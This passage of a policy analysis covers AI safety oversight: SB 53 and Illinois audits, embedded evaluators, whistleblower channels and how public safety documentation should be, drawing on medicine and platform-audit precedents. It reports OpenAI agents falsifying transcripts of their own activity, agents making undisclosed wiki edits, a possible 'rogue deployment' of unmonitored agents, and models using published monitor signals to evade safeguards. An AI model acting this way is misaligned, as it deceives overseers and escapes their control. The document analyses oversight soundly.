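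New York and Illinois have nothing to enforce until 2027. In California, the first prominent test of SB 53 ended early when officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the reporting threshold. A legal non-profit has sued OpenAI over the breach under the state's computer crime law, because only the attorney general can sue under SB 53. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to an Axios report that Bot Mutiny summarises. The commission may therefore see internal safety records that companies do not automatically have to send to the state under California's law.

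### Auditors in Illinois, and perhaps in California

From 2028, auditors required by Illinois will judge whether companies have substantially complied with the state's act. If a company's framework promised a test before each release, the auditor can ask for the result and check its date.

An auditor can do little about a weak framework. One that calls for tests "where appropriate" is easy to follow, and the auditor could truthfully report that the company had complied. The act also does not require the auditor to repeat the tests. The word "substantially" leaves room for argument too, since one skipped test out of fifty might be a minor lapse or might concern the only dangerous model.

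The company chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Financial audits have the same conflict of interest, but they are also subject to detailed standards, professional liability and, for companies listed in the United States, a public body that inspects the auditors. Safety audits of AI companies have hardly any of these safeguards yet. Illinois might get better reports if the state approved the auditors or made companies change them every few years.

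AB 1, a California bill of December 2026, would go further and place independent auditors inside AI companies. These auditors could watch staff make a release decision instead of reconstructing it months later from the company's minutes. They would also be more likely to learn of models that the company had not disclosed to outsiders. US bank supervisors have long kept examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons, and critics have long worried that these examiners come to adopt the bank's views. Because embedded auditors would see commercial secrets every day, companies would have a stronger case for strict confidentiality rules than they do with annual visits.

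### Carnegie's "trust but verify"

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published *Trust but Verify*, a long guide to carrying out California's SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers may lock in rules that do not work if they act too soon, but that serious harm may come first if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence lawmakers need in the meantime. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies verify the claims.

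The guide describes several early decisions as crucial, including which companies the rules cover, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials identify the incident reports that deserve attention. It also recommends that California go beyond the present law by strengthening the organisations that can evaluate models and assess companies, making sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that automates AI research and might then improve very quickly.

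Its account of SB 53 somewhat overstates the "verify" part of "trust but verify". The act lets the attorney general punish false statements but gives the state little of the underlying evidence. A two-paragraph incident report, for example, gives a regulator little to check. The recommendation on incidents would help, but officials also need the power to ask follow-up questions, which the AI Office has under Article 91.

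A sceptic could also object to the first recommendation. There are few qualified evaluators, many of them work for the companies they assess, and paying for more audits before anyone agrees on what to measure may only produce reassuring paperwork. This is a good reason to develop common tests first, but it doesn't justify delaying simpler checks that need no new science, such as whether a promised test took place.

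The guide's writers come from the same small pool. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one writer has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the guide's advisory group is now at OpenAI. These moves show how hard it will be to find experienced auditors with no ties to the industry, though they do not make the recommendations wrong.

### Channels for whistleblowers

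Staff often know about a problem long before a regulator does, as some at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face breach. The AI Office now runs a secure tool that people working with providers can use to report possible violations. The European Commission also opened a channel for downstream providers, who may notice that a model does not behave as its documentation describes. The Commission promises to keep reports made through either channel confidential, and the EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the Act.

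California protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made the report monthly updates on the company's response.

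The definition of who qualifies for whistleblower protection is too narrow. An engineer who builds data pipelines and happens to see a colleague delete a bad result may not qualify, and an outside contractor would not. In New York, an employee would have to rely on general employment law.

### What each check can detect

| Problem | Regulator's review | Outside audit | Whistleblower |
|---|---|---|---|
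| The company skipped a promised test | Only if it asks for the records | Yes | Yes, if staff noticed |
| It left a bad result out of a report | Sometimes, through a request or its own tests | Yes, if the auditor sees the raw results | Yes |
| Its limits are much looser than competitors' | Yes, by comparing frameworks | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Its tests missed a dangerous ability | Yes, if it evaluates the model well | Unlikely | Only if somebody suspects it |
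| Managers pressed staff to change a conclusion | Unlikely | Possibly, through interviews | Yes |

The first column describes the AI Office, because no US state has equivalent powers. The Office is the only one of the three that sees many companies' full documents and can test whether a model matches its maker's claims. But it mostly sees what companies write down, and its 40 safety staff cannot ask about everything.

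Auditors can examine the records behind a document, but usually only long after the release. Whistleblowers can be the fastest source, but authorities can't count on one coming forward, and an employee may be mistaken or know only part of what happened. A tip is most useful to an authority that can act on it. For example, if an employee told the AI Office that a team had stopped a biological test after four days because the scores were rising, the Office could request that test's log, and the company would risk a fine if it sent an incomplete one.

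## How much of the documentation should be public?

About 40 safety staff at the AI Office can read the companies' full reports, while most people with the expertise to criticise those reports see only a summary. Publishing more would let these experts help, but attackers and competitors would read it too, and companies might become more careful about what they admit.

### The case for wide publication

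The Open Data Institute (ODI), a data policy non-profit, wants future rules to require companies to publish their model documentation. The Code only encourages them to consider doing so. The ODI argues that people need this information to make informed decisions and have a say in how companies use data, so researchers, civil society groups and journalists should be able to understand the documents. It also criticises the form's open text boxes because companies can write very little in them. It wants the form to specify what each description must cover and to require a machine-readable format, so that anyone could compare answers from many companies.

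Publishing safety reports could also let outside experts catch errors that the regulator might miss. An office of that size can't have a leading specialist in every branch of virology, hacking, statistics and propaganda. A flaw in a laboratory benchmark may be obvious to someone who has used the technique for years, and that person probably works at a university. Companies may also check their work more carefully if they know unfriendly experts will read it.

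ODI's proposals concern the model documentation, which contains no tests of dangerous capabilities. Security objections to publishing full Model Reports are harder to answer.

### The case for full reports in private

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish evidence and conclusions. OpenAI's voluntary framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also lets the company redact or summarise its disclosures to protect intellectual property or safety.

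For models that companies use in-house, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes publishing only high-level or redacted summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

Companies could also be more candid with the AI Office if their reports stay confidential. An engineer who suspects a safeguard is weak can tell an official plainly, but has a reason to soften the wording if a competitor, a journalist or a plaintiff's lawyer will also read it.

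### The case for less documentation

Microsoft put the third view to the German economics ministry on 10 February 2025, when the Code was in its second draft. The two-page paper, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, is unsigned, but the German parliament's lobby register lists it as a submission by Microsoft Deutschland GmbH (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2026). Microsoft may not have drafted every word, but it presented the paper as its position.

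The draft would have made companies report every six months on whether they were following their frameworks and whether the frameworks were still adequate. Microsoft objected that this would divert safety engineers and researchers "towards producing redundant documentation". It wanted companies to update their reports when a model's risks changed substantially instead. The objection is reasonable because the people who can explain a jailbreak test are often the people who run them, and with a fixed deadline they would have to write reports even when they had nothing new to report.

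Other industry groups agreed. The German industry federation BDI complained of costly reporting burdens in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Twelve digital associations said the third draft was still too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

The final Code met much of Microsoft's objection: the framework assessment became yearly, and companies can skip a six-monthly Model Report update if nothing relevant has changed. Microsoft's president said in July 2025 that the company would probably sign (Reuters' *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines* (2025)), and it did. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft, welcomed the final text's protection of trade secrets (Agence Europe's *BSA on Improvements to the GPAI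 Code of Practice* (2025)). The February paper is therefore weak evidence against the final Code.

No company seems to have published figures on how much safety work its reporting displaces. If each update took six people two weeks, two updates a year would take 120 working days. That is about 0.5% of the yearly working time of 100 safety researchers, but about 11% for a team of five. So the burden could be serious for a small developer but minor for Microsoft.

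The burden on companies is also a better reason to limit how often they must report than to keep their reports confidential. Once a company has written a full report, publishing it takes some legal review and redaction, while a separate public summary means writing another document.

### Does publication help attackers?

Some details would help attackers, such as a working jailbreak or the answers to a test about weapons, and these should stay private on any view of how much to publish. There seems to be no documented case in which a published safety framework or system card made an attack possible, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them is safe, because attackers rarely explain where they got their ideas.

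Charnock and colleagues point out that the AI model itself may also read the documentation. A misaligned model could use a description of the safeguards to evade them. OpenAI's agents falsified transcripts of their own activity during the Hugging Face incident, so this risk is now plausible. A company can safely publish how often its monitor catches bad behaviour, but it should be much more careful about publishing the signals the monitor looks for.

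Private access can also give the public much of the benefit of outside testing in this area. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The testers found several ways around the filters, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards. Publishing the classifiers would have attracted more testers, but also people who would have kept any jailbreaks they found for themselves.

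### Does it reveal valuable methods?

How much should be public depends on the risk. The novice study in the biological example is useful evidence about danger, but a competitor could do little with the success rates. Evidence about AI that speeds up AI research is much more valuable commercially, because it includes how fast a company's own research is going and why.

In 2025, METR reviewed a report on sabotage, the risk that a model secretly works against its developer. Anthropic made relatively small redactions to that report, and METR agreed that the missing details would plausibly help competitors. A year later, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information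 "could accelerate other AI developers".

That reason is commercial, but it is also partly about safety, because faster competitors would leave everyone less time to make models safe. Charnock and colleagues similarly worry that news of a company moving much of its computing to internal research could push its rivals to do the same. The argument for confidentiality is also convenient for a company with secrets to protect, and readers cannot test it without seeing the evidence. A single publication rule for all risks would probably be too strict for research methods or too lenient for biological tests.

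### Does it make companies less candid?

METR read both the private and the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which makes a rare comparison possible. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also wrote that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

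The public sentence was true but didn't show how close the estimate was to the threshold. This mattered because METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

This supports the claim that companies are franker in private, but it doesn't show that publication caused the difference, since short versions also lose caveats for innocent reasons. Companies can also publish embarrassing facts when they want to. Headings in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary by thezvi, refer to the public report's sections on unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources and on training that directly used misaligned behaviour.

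Comparing many reports written only for officials with their public versions would provide better evidence. The AI Office could make that comparison now, but it has not published one.

### Have outsiders found what regulators missed?

Outsiders have found problems that companies missed or kept quiet about. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. One bug had left the work of subagents (agents that another agent starts) unmonitored. Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR had found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

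*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers also discovered OpenAI had kept quiet about agents that made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki.

These cases are good evidence for outside scrutiny but weaker evidence for publishing full reports. METR's monitoring work depended on private access, and the agents on the wiki left traces on a public website. Readers of published documents have mostly found gaps and unannounced changes that the AI Office could also have found, such as the missing training-data summaries and Zhu's unexplained revisions.

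There appears to be no public case of an outsider catching an error that the Office missed when it read a Model Report. This is weak evidence about how many such errors exist, because outsiders can't read the full reports and the Office doesn't publish its assessments of them. There has been more time to gather evidence on the older rules for medicines and online platforms.

### What happened when Europe published clinical data

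Companies that want to sell a new medicine across the EU send the European Medicines Agency detailed reports on their clinical trials. The agency began releasing such reports on request in late 2010, and in October 2016 it started to publish them without waiting for requests. Companies can propose redactions, but the agency decides which to accept. By its own account, it published about 1.3 million pages on 50 medicines in the first year. It accepted only about a quarter of the redactions that companies proposed on commercial grounds, and these affected roughly one page in 10,000.

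The report in the *PTC Therapeutics* case concerned Translarna, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The agency had removed some passages, but PTC wanted the whole report kept confidential. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, recommended a general presumption that such reports are confidential, but the Court required specific reasons for confidentiality.

Tamiflu, a flu drug, is probably the best-known example of what outsiders can do with such reports. Governments had spent billions stockpiling it. Researchers for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, obtained full trial reports from the agency and later from the manufacturer, Roche. In 2014 they concluded that the drug shortened symptoms in adults by less than a day and that there was no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital. The US regulator had already refused to accept that the drug prevented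 serious complications, but the full reports let independent researchers test the claims behind the governments' purchases.

AI differs from medicine in several ways:

- A clinical trial report rarely helps anyone hurt people, whereas parts of a Model Report could.
- Patents and a period of exclusive rights to trial data protect a drug company after publication, while an AI company often depends on keeping its methods secret.
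- Trial reports follow a common structure, so outsiders can reanalyse them. AI companies test in different ways.
- The agency assesses a medicine before its sale and usually publishes after the decision. The AI Office approves nothing, so there is no equivalent moment.

Deciding on redactions also takes staff. The agency suspended most publication in 2018 while it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam after Brexit. Except for data on COVID-19 products, it didn't resume regular publication until 2023. An AI Office with far fewer people would struggle to check every line of every Model Report, but it could require specific reasons for redactions, as the Court does, without adopting the agency's whole system.

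### What happened with the audits of online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to assess the risks of their services and pay for an independent audit every year. Under Article 42, these companies must send the full reports to the Commission and a national regulator, and publish them within three months of receiving the audit. They can remove passages from the public version that are confidential, would expose a serious security weakness, would undermine public security or could harm users, but they have to give the regulators their reasons.

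| | Online platforms | Medicines | Model Reports under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text goes to | Commission and a national regulator | European Medicines Agency | AI Office |
| Public gets | The reports, with some passages removed | The clinical reports, with some passages removed | A summary, where necessary |
| Who decides what to remove | The platform, which gives regulators its reasons | The agency, after the company makes proposals | The company, without filing reasons |
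| Publication | Within three months of receiving the audit | Usually after the decision on the medicine | No deadline |

The first large set of platform reports appeared in late 2024. Many of the auditors publicly reported shortcomings, even though the platforms were paying them. The platforms' own risk assessments were less useful. Article 42 required the platforms to publish them, but civil society groups complained in 2025 that they contained too little data for anyone to check whether the safeguards worked.

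The comparison with AI fails mainly because outsiders can see much of what happens on a platform. A researcher who doubts a claim about harmful videos can open an account and look, but nobody outside an AI company can do the same with an unreleased model or a version without safeguards. Yearly audits are also slow for AI, where a company may replace its best model several times before the next one.

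Still, the rule that companies give reasons would be easy to borrow. If signatories had to send the AI Office a list of what they left out of each summary and why, officials could concentrate on the doubtful omissions. This would add little work for signatories, because they have to make those decisions anyway.

### Publishing later

Delaying publication helps only with information that becomes less sensitive over time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could first tell auditors and regulators how an internal model is related to their public ones, then publish this after a short delay. A company could also describe a security flaw publicly after fixing it.

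If a report is published after the release, public criticism comes too late to affect that release. If OpenAI had published a full report on GPT-5.6 Sol three months after releasing the model, the report would have appeared five weeks after GPT-6 Astra came out. Outsiders could still have found mistakes in methods that OpenAI was using again.

A delay in publication works better with a fixed end date, because the company would then have to ask for more time and explain why. Without one, information could stay confidential until someone notices that it no longer needs to be.

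### Access for vetted researchers

ODI cites another part of the Digital Services Act, Article 40, as an example of how law can create new ways to examine companies. Under Article 40, researchers apply to a national regulator for access to a platform's data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but must then propose another way to provide the data.

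A similar scheme for AI could let a virologist read the full account of a biological test on a secure system. If she found that the test underestimates the model's abilities, she could publish that finding without revealing the questions. This would address the argument about missing expertise better than a public summary does, with much less risk than full publication.

The European precedent's detailed rules for access to non-public data took effect only in October 2025, so there is little research to judge them by. Companies may also resist sharing data. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to data that was already public.

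Article 78 of the AI Act has no general procedure for showing confidential reports to researchers, and the scientific panel and appointed experts work for the Commission. Giving researchers wider access would probably require new legislation or the companies' consent. The rules would also have to specify how much past work for AI companies disqualifies someone, because many of the best experts have done some.

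### A reviewer who certifies the redactions

The remaining option is for an outsider to read the full text and tell the public whether the company removed too much. METR did this in METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave it both the full and the redacted versions, and asked it to consider four questions:

1. What kind of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
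2. Did METR agree with the published reasons?
3. Did the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency?
4. Did any redaction matter to METR's disagreements with the report?

METR found the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could trust that nothing else had been removed. METR also thought readers needed to know more about how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in capability between models, so the company added a description of the evidence it had shared to the public version. Over successive drafts, the number of significant issues METR raised fell from six to three, partly because Anthropic dealt with some of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) used the same approach for a later model, Claude Opus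 4.6.

A certificate of this kind does not cover evidence that a company leaves out of a report altogether, because there is then nothing to redact. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit non-public evidence. Summaries leave out most of the full report, so the reviewer would have to judge more broadly whether a summary gives a fair impression of it.

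The company may also control what the reviewer can publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 that evaluators inside the company could publish their findings without its editorial control. He would still allow redactions for security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and other people's confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. However, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November assessment. OpenAI had a similarly broad right when METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face incident.

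Charnock and colleagues want a narrower rule for embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They consider four levels of disclosure: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, and a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every three months. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. They note that an exit clause letting companies block publication might persuade more of them to take part. But a company would be most tempted to use the clause when the findings were bad, so the public would miss the reports it most needed.

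Funding is another difficulty. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund embedded evaluators, and that there are no standards yet for what they should see or how they should report. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could pay for many evaluators, but Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so readers may wonder how willing it would be to criticise a major developer.

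This arrangement can work across several companies. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and other non-public information. METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. The public learned of this important and unwelcome finding without seeing all the underlying material. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that METR did not mark every place in the report where it had removed supporting context.

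Certification would be more credible if the AI Office chose the reviewer and companies paid through a common fund. The reviewer could then compare each full Model Report with its public summary and publish an opinion, including how much of the important evidence the summary left out. Readers who never saw the evidence could then tell how much they were taking on trust, as they could with METR's November assessment, which includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.
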